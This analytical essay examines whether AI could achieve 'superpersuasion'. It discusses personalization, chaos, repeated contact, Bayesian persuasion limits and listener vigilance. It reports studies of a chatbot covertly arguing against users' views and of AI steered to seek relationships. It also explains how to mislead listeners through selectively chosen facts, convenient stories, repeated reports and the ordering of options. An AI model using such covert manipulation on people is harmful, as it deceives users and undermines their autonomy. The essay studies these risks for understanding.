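Six or ten demographic facts describe very little of a person. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny gives the example of an advertiser who shows a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan, because fans of one genre often like the other. But this fan can't stand elves. Age and education wouldn't reveal that, while a few months of conversations with a chatbot might, because people often confide in chatbots and a chatbot can ask questions. Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result doesn't settle the matter, and repeat in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that it might be a lower bound on what AI can do with personal information.

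Experiments have barely tested this possibility. In late 2025, *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found only one study that had explicitly used personalization. More data about a person also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The models of individual people described in the previous section drew on detailed answers, but in one large test their answers correlated at only about 0.2 with the real person's. If predictions of persuasive effects were no better than that, even a τ of 2 would raise the gain from ten messages from 1.54 to only 1.66 points.

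Conversation makes a profile less necessary, because listeners reveal what they care about. If a man says he opposes a bridge because of the noise, the persuader can talk about noise without buying any data. So when an experiment compares chatbots with and without a profile, even the chatbot without one can fit its messages to the listener. That may be one reason personalization added just 0.4 points in the study of 19 models.

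*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) offers weak evidence that an AI persuades better when it learns about the person during the conversation. Among conversations with the same AI model, opinions moved further when the AI asked personal questions and when it tailored what it said. The association with tailoring was only about a fifth as strong as the one with calls to action. These are correlations, and an AI may well save its calls to action for listeners who are already changing their minds.

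A persuader can also make up for not knowing the listener by making more claims. Suppose one claim in ten matters to a given person, and the persuader doesn't know which. If it makes three claims, the chance that at least one matters is 27%. If it makes 37, as the unrestricted AI did in the contests with experts, the chance is 98%. Personal information should therefore help most when messages are short. That would fit the results for iPhone ads and for Salvi's debates, in which GPT-4 was told to write only a sentence or two at each stage. However, no experiment has varied length and personalization together.

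### Unpredictable moments and predictable averages

Some things about a person may be impossible to predict, however much data a persuader has. This argument comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Forecasts beat the historical average for only about ten days, because small errors in today's measurements keep growing. Better measurements help little. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days.

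Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions. Researchers don't know whether the whole brain does. If it does, uncertainty at the scale of atoms could grow until even a superintelligence could not predict exactly what a person will say or do, such as how they will answer a question next Tuesday.

A persuader doesn't need to. Nobody can forecast the weather in Cairo on a given day next July, but it will very probably be hot, and someone selling fans can plan accordingly. In the same way, suppose a listener's reaction to a message is

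average reaction to that message + momentary variation.

If the second term is equally likely to help or hurt any message, it doesn't change which message is best, and it averages out over many listeners.

Chaos does limit a persuader when how well a message fits a person depends on the moment. A joke that works on a woman when she is cheerful may annoy her when she is tired. If half the variance in personal effects comes from passing moods that nobody can foresee, r can't rise above √0.5, or 0.71, however complete the profile. At a τ of 2, the gain from ten messages would then be at most 2.67 points, instead of 3.44. In some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably, so predictions based on last year's records of a person might be wrong.

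In a conversation, the persuader can recover part of this loss by noticing that the woman sounds tired and adjusting. An expert pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long either, but keeps the ball where the next flip can control it. The persuader can make such corrections only while the contact lasts. Chaos is therefore a good argument against the possibility of a puppeteer who can use a few words to make someone do a precise thing at a precise time. It is a much weaker argument against the influence of an adviser who talks to the same person every day.

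### A hundred profiles or a weakness in everyone

The forum writer whose scale runs from the car salesman to the puppeteer doubts that tailoring messages to each person would add much, even if it were possible. Advertisers and religions already adjust their messages for different groups, and the writer thinks about a hundred audience profiles would capture most of what motivates people.

Whether a hundred profiles are enough depends on how many separate traits determine what persuades a person. If a single trait such as party explains most of the variation, a hundred are more than enough. But if there are 20 independent yes-or-no traits that matter equally, they can combine in about a million ways. A hundred profiles can cover all the combinations of only six traits (64 combinations), which account for 30% of the personal variance. With a τ of 2, the gain from ten messages would be 2.28 points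 with those profiles and 3.44 points with a full description of every person.

Experiments so far suggest that tailoring a message to more traits adds little. Tappin and colleagues needed only one trait to gain an advantage, and Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from using nine. But researchers chose traits that are easy to ask about, and these overlap. A person's party, for example, already reveals a good deal about their age, religion and moral values. Details that voter files don't record, such as a fear of debt or a quarrel with a brother, might matter more in a particular decision.

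The strongest reason to expect such personal weak points is that people's preferences are often incoherent. Suppose the councillor from the bridge example has one sum of money to spend. He prefers the bridge to the library when he thinks about traffic, the library to a tax cut when he thinks about his children, and the tax cut to the bridge when he thinks about his voters' bills. His preferences are circular, so none of the three is his real favourite.

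An adviser who knows this can get whichever result she wants by choosing the order of the discussion. If she wants the library, she first asks him to compare the tax cut with the bridge. He picks the tax cut, and she then asks whether he wouldn't rather have the library. If she wants the bridge, she starts with the library and the tax cut, he picks the library, and she then brings up the traffic. If she wants the tax cut, she starts with the bridge and the library. She never has to tell him anything false. A colleague who doesn't know about the circle couldn't plan the conversation this way.

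In decision theory, someone with such circular preferences can become a "money pump", who pays a small fee for each swap and ends up with what he had at the start. The commenter who used the example of the house and the sports car suggests that the further a person's preferences are from fully coherent, the more room a persuader has.

That room is probably largest in decisions where the options are close. The adviser can lead the councillor round the circle because the councillor would be fairly content with any of the three projects. His circle could not include burning down the library, because he would reject that in every comparison. He may also notice that the adviser keeps changing the subject, or go home and compare all three projects at once. If most people shared the same circle, a broadcaster could exploit it with a single well-ordered advertisement, without any personal data. The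 argument for personalization therefore requires circles that differ from person to person, and nobody has measured how common those are in decisions that people care about.

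## Repetition without fatigue

An adviser who wants to lead someone round a circle of preferences, or catch them in the right mood, does better with daily contact, which a machine can provide. At the prices in Tannenbaum's sales trial, talking to one person daily for a year would cost about $22 with the AI and about $1,240 with human staff, and the staff would also get tired. Some believers in superpersuasion therefore argue that a machine could move a person slightly each day for years, and that even without a brilliant message, the small effects might add up to more than any human could achieve.

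### Adding up effects that fade

Suppose each contact moves the listener by d points, and a share r of the total effect survives until the next contact. After n contacts, the total is

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

which approaches d/(1 − r) as n grows. With d = 3 and r = 0.7, the first contact adds 3 points. By the second contact 2.1 of them remain, so the total rises to 5.1. It reaches 8.3 after five contacts and 9.7 after ten, and it never passes 10. At that level the listener loses 3 points between contacts, which is exactly what the next one puts back. If the persuader then misses five contacts in a row, less than 2 points remain.

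Talking more often raises r, because each effect has less time to fade. In the study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 39% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, that means 97% remains after a day and 80% after a week. The next table shows where the total levels off when d is 3 points. The third column assumes that every contact adds the full 3 points. The last column assumes that the listener has a ceiling of 40 points for the whole series of conversations and that each contact closes the same share of the remaining gap.

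| Time between contacts | Share that survives (r) | Limit with constant gains | Limit with a ceiling of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 0.39 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 11 days | 0.70 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| A week | 0.80 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| A day | 0.97 | 100 | 29.2 |

A limit of 100 points for daily contact is impossible in practice, so the gain from each contact must shrink at some point. With a listener ceiling of L, the limit becomes d/(1 − r × (1 − d/L)), which never exceeds L even if nothing fades. Frequent repetition can therefore bring a weak persuader close to the ceiling without any new kind of message, which is the best version of the argument for patience.

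Most of a real effect apparently fades fast, though, and a small part lasts. In the contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months, whereas a steady loss of 61% a month would leave less than 1% after five. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect on moral judgments that lasted at least two weeks. A persuader who plans to stop talking before the decision can rely only on the part that lasts.

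For the total to keep growing, something other than the messages has to sustain it. A woman whose chatbot interests her in a political movement might start reading its newsletter and then join a local group, whose members repeat the case when the chatbot isn't there. Let s be the share of the current effect that these new surroundings add back between contacts. The limit, ignoring the ceiling, is then

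d / (1 − r − s).

With d = 3 and r = 0.7, an s of 0.2 raises the limit from 10 points to 30. At an s of 0.3, the effect doesn't level off but grows until the listener's view can move no further. Growing trust would instead make d larger with each contact.

A television experiment suggests that s is often small. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month. The viewers' beliefs about current events changed a good deal, as did some of their political attitudes. But most went back to Fox when the payments ended, and the effects largely receded.

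### Hearing the same thing again

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to read and understand, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found an effect of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the comparison. Most such studies use trivia that few participants know, so the effect may be smaller for opinions that people have already thought about.

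Each further repetition adds less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The second viewing raised truth ratings the most, and the ratings then followed a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of viewings raises the ratings by the same amount, so 27 viewings raise them only about 4.8 times as much as the first repeat does. If the curve continued that far, seeing a statement daily for a year would raise them about 8.5 times as much.

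That estimate leaves out forgetting. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) varied the time between the first and second viewing of a statement. When the second came straight after the first, people rated repeated statements about 0.7 points truer than new ones on a seven-point scale. After a month the difference was about 0.1.

Repeating an advertisement can eventually do harm. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) pooled the experiments on this. People's attitude towards a brand improved up to about ten exposures and then got worse, while their memory of the ad was still improving at the eighth. A common explanation is that early exposures make an ad familiar and give people time to take in what it says, while later ones mostly bore or annoy them. People may also start to question the advertiser's motives.

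These results weaken the argument from tirelessness, because the listener still gets tired. A machine gains little from being able to repeat a slogan ten thousand times, and more from being able to make the same case in a different way each day and fit it to whatever the person is talking about.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came close to testing this. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

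| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The 21 points are not directly comparable with the 14 points that AI achieved in the contests with experts. If individual answers on the 0-to-100 scale used in those contests had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would be 9 points, and an effect of 0.034 standard deviations would be less than one point.

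Sampling error is unlikely to explain why the effect was so small. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the difference between any two would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for covert argument would run from about −0.05 to +0.12. Even the top of that range is only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their conclusion is about how often people will sit through such conversations. The limit on how far a listener can be persuaded could still be very high, and the openly persuasive conversation in their experiment had a large effect.

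The comparison also favours the open conversation because it came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had much less time to fade than those of most of the covert arguments. If only 15% of it lasted as long as the effects in the contests with experts, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05, not far above the covert chatbot's effect. The covert effect would presumably have faded by then too.

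No group had eight weeks of open conversations, which matters more for the argument from repetition. The experiment compared occasional covert arguments with one concentrated attempt, so it can't show how much a second or an eighth attempt would have added.

### Too hidden or too rare

The covert chatbot's arguments may have failed because people seldom heard them or because the arguments did little when they were heard. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate these steps, following the political scientist John Zaller: a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. As a rough formula,

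average effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who do.

Since 0.034 is about one eleventh of 0.36, Velez and colleagues would have got their result if one user in eleven had had a single full-strength conversation near the end and nobody else had heard anything persuasive. They would also have got it if every user had heard dozens of arguments that each had almost no effect. The second possibility would seriously weaken the argument from repetition, but the first would hardly affect it.

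Looking separately at users who often raised the subject would help less than it seems, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy every week differ from people who never do. They may know more and be harder to persuade. A better experiment would randomly vary how often the chatbot itself could bring up the policy.

Secrecy alone is a poor explanation for the small effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British policy issues, so hiding the intent should help. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. A version that was not told to persuade, but could still give relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points. This was not detectably different from the effect of the standard version, which was told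 to persuade.

The same study suggests that short replies can also persuade. The researchers told another version to keep its replies as short as possible, which cut the conversations from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26 to 18. Belief still fell by 13.8 points. By the earlier estimates, making eight fewer claims should reduce the effect by 1.5 points at most, too little for this experiment to detect.

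The only version that did credibly worse had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. A covert chatbot could face much the same limit. Someone who asks for help with a tax form will notice if the reply contains 18 claims about why tax rates are too low, so the chatbot can add a sentence or two at most. Staying hidden would then weaken the argument by limiting how much of it the chatbot can include, even though people don't resist the argument for being hidden.

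Rare and superficial contact therefore seems the likelier explanation. It also limits any persuader that depends on the user to choose the subject. A chatbot could get around this limit by bringing up the policy every day, but that might drive its users to another chatbot.

### Varied arguments from a familiar partner

Defenders of the argument from repetition can reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of relationship. They have in mind an AI companion that openly discusses politics with someone who trusts it. Research on such relationships has only begun.

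*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations close to the kind needed to test this. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly discussions with the same AI model on the same subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). The models had instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and keep the discussion on the subject, but not to argue for a particular position. After each ten-turn discussion, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion.

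These ratings can't establish whether persuasion accumulates. The dataset, which Carrillo and colleagues published for others to analyse, has no control group of people who had no conversations. Adding up four answers to "how much has this changed your opinion" would also count a person who moved back and forth as someone who moved a long way. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions. Some of the rest may have lost interest before the first conversation, but people who find an AI tiresome can leave, and those who stay may be unusually receptive.

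A larger trial, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), concerned attachment. About 2,000 people talked to an AI every day for four weeks, half about politics and half about emotional matters. For half of the participants, the AI also received summaries of earlier conversations, covering the person's preferences, their feelings, and the advice it had already given. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user.

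In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen presents the results for the UK AI Security Institute team that ran the trial. Over the month, people sought the AI's company more even though they enjoyed it less. So daily contact with an AI doesn't wear out in quite the way an advertisement does, because people may keep coming back after the pleasure has faded. They became most attached to versions that were only moderately relationship-seeking, and less attached to those that pushed too hard for closeness.

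Gausen also says that influence accumulates over time and can increase with repeated exposure. This may well be true of attachment, but Gausen gives no evidence in the talk that opinions move further with each conversation. A person can be fond of a companion for years without adopting its political views.

Trust also doesn't necessarily grow with repeated contact and make each conversation more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people relied heavily on an AI from the start, and a run of correct answers didn't raise that reliance. But five short conversations are weak evidence about how trust would develop over a year of friendship.

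Even a trusted partner would need something new to say. The unrestricted AI averaged 37 claims per conversation in the contests with experts. At that rate, a year of daily conversations with no repeated claims would contain about 13,500 claims, or 8.5 doublings of the number in one conversation. If claims spread over a year worked as well as claims in one sitting, and none of their effect faded, the earlier estimates of 1.4 to 2.6 points per doubling would give a total of 26 to 36 points, compared with 14 for one conversation. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and hardly any policy has 13,500 separate claims in its favour. Still, it suggests that variety could multiply the effect by two or three, but not by hundreds.

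A fairly small experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers could give one group an open conversation about the same policy every week for eight weeks, with new arguments each time, and give another group a single conversation in the last week. Suppose one conversation moves opinion by 9 points and 80% of the effect survives each week. The weekly group should finish about 37 points from where it started if every conversation adds its full effect, about 23 points if the listener ceiling is 40, and only 9 if nothing accumulates. With 300 people in each group, the standard error would be about 2 points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

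## What a rational listener can be made to believe

The arguments from better drafts, richer profiles and daily contact all depend on listeners continuing to respond to better messages. Sceptics reply that listeners track the truth, and the strict form of this claim is a theorem. If a perfectly rational listener knows how a persuader chooses what to say, no way of choosing messages can raise the listener's belief on average.

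### Why the average can't move

A rational listener in this sense gives each claim a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the councillor from the bridge example thinks the old bridge has a 20% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4. Inspectors find cracks in 90% of unsafe bridges and 30% of safe ones, so a report of cracks would triple his odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A clean report would instead cut them to 1 to 28, or 3.4%.

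He can also work out beforehand how likely each result is. The chance of cracks is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%, so his average belief after the inspection will be

0.42 × 43% + 0.58 × 3.4% = 20%,

which is where he started. This is true of any evidence. If he expected a report to raise his belief on average, he should have raised it already. The average runs over the results the inspection might have, not over people. If the inspectors do find cracks, every councillor who reads the report will become more worried.

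### The prosecutor and the judge

A persuader can still achieve a lot within this rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both think that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks a defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but has to report whatever he finds.

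The judge would acquit everybody without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and clears the other 40. The judge therefore thinks an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions even though the judge knows that only 30 defendants are guilty and that he designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

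The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts only when her belief in a defendant's guilt reaches a threshold. She acquits at a belief of 0 just as she does at 30%, so he loses no convictions by clearing 40 of the 100 defendants. Her beliefs must still average 30%, so her belief about the other 60 rises to 50%, which is enough for her to convict. The judge gains nothing, because she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

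Without a threshold, this kind of persuasion may achieve nothing. If a donor gave £1 for every percentage point of confidence that a charity works, no selection of evidence could change the average gift. When there is a threshold, a persuader may benefit from being frank. A car salesman can tell some customers that a model isn't right for them, which makes his recommendation more credible to the rest.

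### A general bound

The same reasoning limits any persuader. Let q be the chance that the listener's belief ends up at p or higher. Those cases alone contribute at least q × p to the average belief, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. Since the average has to equal the starting belief,

q ≤ starting belief / p.

For the judge, this gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so no plan can beat the prosecutor's. If a listener thinks a claim is 1% likely, even the cleverest persuader has at most a 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%, chance of raising her belief to 90%.

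The limit is lower still when the claim is false. Among the cases that reach p, the claim must be true in at least a share p, so false cases can number at most (1 − p)/p times the true ones. The chance that a false claim gets that far is therefore at most

starting belief × (1 − p) / (p × (1 − starting belief)).

| Starting belief | Belief needed | Highest chance of reaching it | Highest chance if the claim is false |
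|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

So even perfect rationality gives a listener little protection in a close decision, where a persuader can usually convince her of a falsehood. The bound on persuasion is strict only when she finds the claim far-fetched or demands near certainty.

None of the routes to superpersuasion raises these limits. A persuader who writes a million drafts and sends the best one is following a selection rule, and a listener who knows the rule allows for it. A year of daily conversation counts as one long message. The chance that her belief reaches 90% at any point during that year is still at most 1.1%, because the persuader could have stopped there. Freedom to lie or hide results doesn't help either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader gains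 at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, including games in which the persuader can make false claims without penalty or withhold results.

All this assumes an exceptional listener. She knows how the persuader chooses messages, and how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. She works out everything that follows from what she hears and forgets none of it. Dropping any one of these assumptions can remove the protection.

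### True facts from a biased reporter

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener's conclusion should depend on why the speaker mentioned those three.

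*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a later LessWrong post, calculates the effect. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the reporter picked the three flips blindly, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, and the listener should be 89% sure. If the reporter always mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, or 6%. A listener who wrongly assumes blind picking ends up at 89% instead of 6%, even though everything the reporter said was true.

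More facts make the error worse. Suppose a coin favours heads, but a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that it favours tails. If each tail, taken at face value, doubles her odds that it favours tails, ten tails multiply them by 1,024 and bring her to 91%. Sixty flips of this coin will almost certainly include at least ten tails, so the persuader can report those and leave out the rest. A listener who knew the selection rule would have had about a one in a thousand chance of being misled this far.

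Yudkowsky warns against ignoring a speaker altogether for being one-sided, because the facts the speaker presents are still evidence. In a comment under the essay, he adds that a listener's belief should rise while a clever arguer talks and drop sharply when the arguer stops, since stopping suggests that the arguer has run out of points. This signal may be missing when the arguer is an AI. If a system can produce 37 claims for either side of a question, the length of its list is no evidence that its side is right, and the listener can judge only how good the claims are.

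### A better story about the same facts

A persuader doesn't always need new facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies listeners who already know the facts but rely on others to interpret them. In its model, a listener accepts a new interpretation if it makes the known facts more probable than her own interpretation did.

An investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. She assumes that one unknown success rate applies to all five, and that every rate was equally likely before she saw the record. Her estimate for the next company is then (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. The entrepreneur tells her that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Counting only those three makes her estimate (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

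She accepts his story because it fits the results better. The chance of exactly this record was 1.7% on her view and 8.3% on his. But in the example her view is the true one. He chose the turning point after seeing the results, and she doesn't allow for that. If she had thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance of a change, equally likely at any of the four possible points, and had averaged over all the possibilities, she would have arrived at 61%. Her mistake is a form of the winner's curse, because she judges the best-fitting story as if it were the only one the entrepreneur could have told.

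Even this trusting listener has a limit. A story that makes a claim very likely has to treat the facts as strong evidence for it, and if the claim was improbable to begin with, such a story makes the facts improbable too. In symbols, Bayes' rule gives

new belief = starting belief × chance of the facts if the claim is true / chance of the facts overall,

with both chances calculated under the new story. The chance on top can't exceed 1, and the listener rejects the story unless the one underneath is at least as high as under her own view. So

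new belief ≤ starting belief / chance of the facts on her own view.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker selling an investment fund. The customer thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that good funds have a high return in 75% of years and bad ones in 25%. This fund had a high return last year. He would have given that a 35% chance, and it makes him 43% sure that the fund is good. The broker can't persuade him that only good funds ever have high returns, because a high return would then have had only a 20% chance, less than the 35% under his own view. She can make him at most 0.2/0.35, or 57%, sure that the fund is good, which is enough if he needs to be 50% sure to invest. If he thought that only 10% of funds were good, she could make him at most 33% sure, and no story would make him invest.

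The limit disappears when the listener's own view makes the facts unlikely, as it does for any long, messy record. To take someone from 1% to 90%, a persuader needs facts that had at most a 1.1% chance under that view. Seven flips of a fair coin are enough, since any particular sequence has a chance of 1 in 128, or 0.8%, and a political career or a company's accounts contain far more detail. To a listener who will consider any story, the persuader can say that the exact sequence of flips had to happen if the claim is true and could not have happened otherwise.

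The assumption that listeners will entertain every story is unrealistic, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam say. An investor open to any story would end up 99% confident in the entrepreneur's next company, compared with 80% if she considers only stories about turning points. Facts with a single accepted meaning also protect her. Someone who knows that a candidate is 29 can't accept any story in which that person becomes US president next year. But additional facts that are open to interpretation help the persuader. The persuader also does better by telling each listener a different story in private than by telling everyone the same one, because people start from different beliefs and interpretations.

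### Copies and lapses of memory

A listener may know exactly what each report means and still fail to notice that several reports repeat the same information. Suppose a true report doubles the odds of a claim, and ten websites repeat it in different words. A listener who treats these as ten independent reports multiplies the odds by 1,024 instead of doubling them. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a persuader with an unlimited number of signals can lead a listener who ignores such connections to any belief. An AI can reword a report any number of times, so the number of versions is unlikely to limit its power to persuade.

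Forgetting causes similar errors. A woman who hears the same fact on ten days, and forgets each time that she has already counted it, counts it ten times, like the reader of the ten websites. If she remembers a claim but forgets that a paid advocate made it, she no longer knows the selection rule and can go as wrong as the listener who trusted the coin reporter. And if she remembers encouraging results longer than disappointing ones, she is left with a selected sample even when the persuader reports everything.

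### How hard it is to find the right facts

Selecting facts can also be computationally hard. Deciding whether any selection of true facts will persuade a listener is NP-complete, by Wojtowicz's theorem, mentioned earlier. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

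The checking is straightforward if someone has listed all the possibilities with their probabilities. The checker removes those that the chosen facts rule out, then calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to possibilities in which the claim is true. Such a list rarely exists in practice, and when there are too many possibilities to write down, even the checking may be hard.

Finding a selection can be proved hard by translating a known hard problem into it. Wojtowicz's published translation starts from exact cover, the problem of choosing sets that together include every item, with no two sets overlapping. The translation contains a mistake, because it only ensures that no item is in all the chosen sets at once. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} pass that test, although each pair overlaps.

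The theorem is still true, because another hard problem, set cover, can be translated into this one. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some small number of the available sets is enough to include every item. For example, suppose a lawyer wants the jury to think the defendant guilty. There are four versions of how he did it, six innocent explanations that witnesses could rule out, and a seventh that nobody can. If each of the six has a weight of 4 and each other possibility has a weight of 1, the jury's belief in his guilt starts at 4/29, or about 14%.

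Each of four witnesses rules out some innocent explanations, but also one version of the crime:

| Witness | Innocent explanations ruled out |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | 4, 5 and 6 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 5 |

If the lawyer calls A and B, the seventh innocent explanation and two versions of the crime remain, and belief in guilt rises to 67%. Any other pair brings it to only 18%. Adding C to A and B lowers it to 50%, and calling all four witnesses lowers it to zero, because no version of the crime is left. The lawyer therefore has to rule out the other six innocent explanations with as few witnesses as possible, which is a set cover problem. Choosing the best witnesses in larger trials built this way is as hard as set cover.

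Sceptics can use the theorem to argue that search soon requires too much computation. With 60 facts there are about 10¹⁸ selections, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need 36 years to try them all. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time.

But the listener has the same problem, with a slower brain and only a few minutes to think. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) shows that it is also computationally hard to find a small set of variables that explains data one already has, and uses this to account for how people can learn something new without receiving new information. A persuader with more computing power can therefore build a case from facts that the listener already knew but had never connected. The listener can check that those facts support the claim, but to rebut it he may need a different combination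 of facts, which could be just as hard to find. A juror who has heard only witnesses A and B can confirm that their testimony points to guilt without suspecting that witnesses C and D would have cleared the defendant.

Both arguments depend on how often hard cases occur, and NP-completeness means only that some exist. The difficulty in the trial comes from witnesses who both help and harm the lawyer's case. If no witness did harm, she could call them all. Selection is also easy when every fact is a separate measurement and the claim is that the average is high, since the persuader can report the highest numbers. And a persuader rarely needs the best possible selection. In set cover, repeatedly picking the set that adds the most new items usually gives a fairly good answer quickly. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how well a machine would do with the facts of an ordinary political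 question.

### How much trust a persuader needs

Kamenica and Gentzkow's bound applies to the average change in belief of a listener who knows how the persuader selects evidence. It doesn't limit how far a listener who is mistaken about the selection can be moved, and ten well-chosen coin flips were enough to raise such a listener's belief from 1% to 91%. Most listeners are somewhere in between, because they have some suspicion about how the evidence was selected but aren't certain.

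Suppose an adviser makes a very strong case for a claim. The listener believes that an honest adviser would make such a case only if the claim were true, but she sees a chance s that this one is a manipulator, who could make an equally strong case either way. She then expects to hear the case for certain if the claim is true, and with probability s if it is false, so hearing it multiplies her odds by 1/s. If s is 10%, a claim she thought 1% likely can rise to no more than 9%. To bring her to 90%, the persuader needs s to be below 0.11%, the figure in the last row of the table of limits.

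A slight suspicion is therefore good protection against far-fetched claims, but it also makes the same listener doubt surprising truths that she can't check for herself. Even if an honest adviser told her one, she would consider it at most 9% likely to be true.

The politician in the earlier story trusted her AI adviser because it had often been right. Under Bayes' rule, a good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest adviser is more likely than a manipulator to build one. A patient manipulator would also give good advice until it had enough to gain from lying. So for a fully rational listener, a hundred correct warnings are strong evidence that the adviser is competent but very weak evidence that it is honest.

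## How well real listeners resist, and how they adapt

Sceptics about superpersuasion think that ordinary listeners have good defences, even though few people calculate likelihood ratios and fewer know how a speaker chose what to tell them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, proposed that humans have mental mechanisms that protect them from accidental and deliberate misinformation. One of those colleagues, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that mass persuasion nearly always fails and that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy.

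### Why communication needs careful listeners

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier started from a rule, which he credited to Richard Dawkins and a colleague, that communication in any species has to benefit both the sender and the receiver on average. If signals mostly harmed the animals that received them, those animals would evolve to ignore them.

Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A lame or old gazelle couldn't do it, so the jump is good evidence that the gazelle would outrun the dogs, and the dogs benefit from paying attention to it. A human foetus has no way to prove how much food it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to get more, its mother produces large amounts of her own to resist, and she ends up giving about what she would have given anyway.

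Mercier thinks human listeners started out suspicious and gradually became more open, although people often imagine that they started out gullible and grew suspicious. When a person points to show a chimpanzee where something is, the chimpanzee usually ignores the gesture, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another. Humans accept far more information than other apes do, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely only because they check it.

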